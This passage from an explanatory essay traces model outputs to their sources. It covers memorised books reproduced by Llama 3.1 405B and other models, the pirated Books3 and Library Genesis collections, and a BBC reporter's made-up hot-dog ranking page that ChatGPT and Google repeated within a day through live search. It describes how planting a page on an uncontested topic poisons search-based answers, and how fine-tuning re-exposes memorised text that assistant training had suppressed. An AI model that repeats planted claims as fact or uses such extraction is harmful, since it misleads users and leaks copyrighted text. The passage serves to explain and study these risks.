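Liu and colleagues argued by elimination that the models had learned this text before the fine-tuning, but they didn't trace it to particular training documents. In a test on *The Handmaid's Tale*, fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels recovered about as much text as fine-tuning on Murakami's, while fine-tuning on machine-written stories recovered very little. Liu and colleagues think this is because the models had seen Woolf's novels during pretraining, but it could also be because her prose is more like a published novel than the machine-written stories are.

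Stronger evidence comes from Llama 3.1 405B, whose developer released the weights from before and after assistant training. The pretrained version reproduced as much as 92% of a book, with runs of up to 2,680 words. The assistant version reproduced only 10.5–24.5%, and fine-tuning it on Murakami raised this to 49.7–80.3%. The text was therefore already in the model before fine-tuning, and assistant training had mostly suppressed it.

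It's much less clear how many training documents contained the text. A novel is one source, but a training corpus may hold several complete copies, along with excerpts, reviews and pages of quotations. More popular books were easier to reproduce (the correlation with the number of reader ratings was 0.70), perhaps because the models had seen more copies of them. Removing one file might then change very little, as Grosse and colleagues' scores suggested for the opening line of *Anna Karenina*.

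Liu and colleagues suspect that some of the models trained on complete pirated copies. They searched for the longest passages the models reproduced in two web corpora, which total over 8 trillion tokens but are not the models' own training corpora. About 90% of the passages longer than 150 words had no exact match. But when the search ignored capital letters and punctuation, only about 13% had no match, so most of these passages were available on the web in nearly the same form.

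They also found that 80 of the 81 books were in Books3 or Library Genesis, two collections of pirated books. One book outside the collections is too few for a comparison, so this shows that pirated copies were available, but not that the models used them. The three models reproduced much the same parts of the same books, which suggests that their training data overlapped, whether in web pages, pirated copies or both.

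### A made-up page found by live search

In February 2026, Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, tested how easily he could plant a false claim in a chatbot's answers. As he describes in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he published a page on his website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first and cited a contest in South Dakota that never took place. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google were repeating his claims as fact.

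The causal link here is strong even though nobody used an attribution method. Germain had invented the details, so at first they existed on only one page. The quick result also points to live search, because a developer couldn't have trained and released a new model on that page overnight. Futurism explains that the trick works when the training data doesn't answer a question and the tools search the web instead. The page also had hardly any competition, since Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* found that practically nobody had been searching for the topic.

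A user who doubts an answer like this can often follow a link to the page and see that Germain ranked himself first. But Germain found that tools sometimes give no link, or link to a page that doesn't contain the information, and that few people click the links. If he had deleted the page on the first day, a tool that searched again would not have found the claim.

Deleting the page became less useful once other people wrote about it. When a Business Insider reporter published a rival page that ranked her first, a chatbot still named Germain as the champion. He thinks this was mainly because the BBC and several blogs had repeated his claim by then, even though the BBC article described it as false. An answer based on live search can therefore gain several supporting sources within weeks, much as an answer can have several sources in a training corpus.

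Later coverage can also correct an answer without retraining. On February 25, an anonymous commenter on Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026) reported that Grok, xAI's chatbot, was already describing Germain's page as a deliberate fake. One unverified comment is weak evidence, but a tool that searches the web could easily have found the articles that exposed the trick.

Correcting the scanned papers from the 1950s wouldn't have the same effect on GPT-4o. A developer would have to find the error in every document that contains it and then train a new model, or train the existing one to stop using the phrase. Snoswell and colleagues point out that filtering out every document with the words "vegetative electron microscopy" would also remove the articles that explain why the phrase is wrong.
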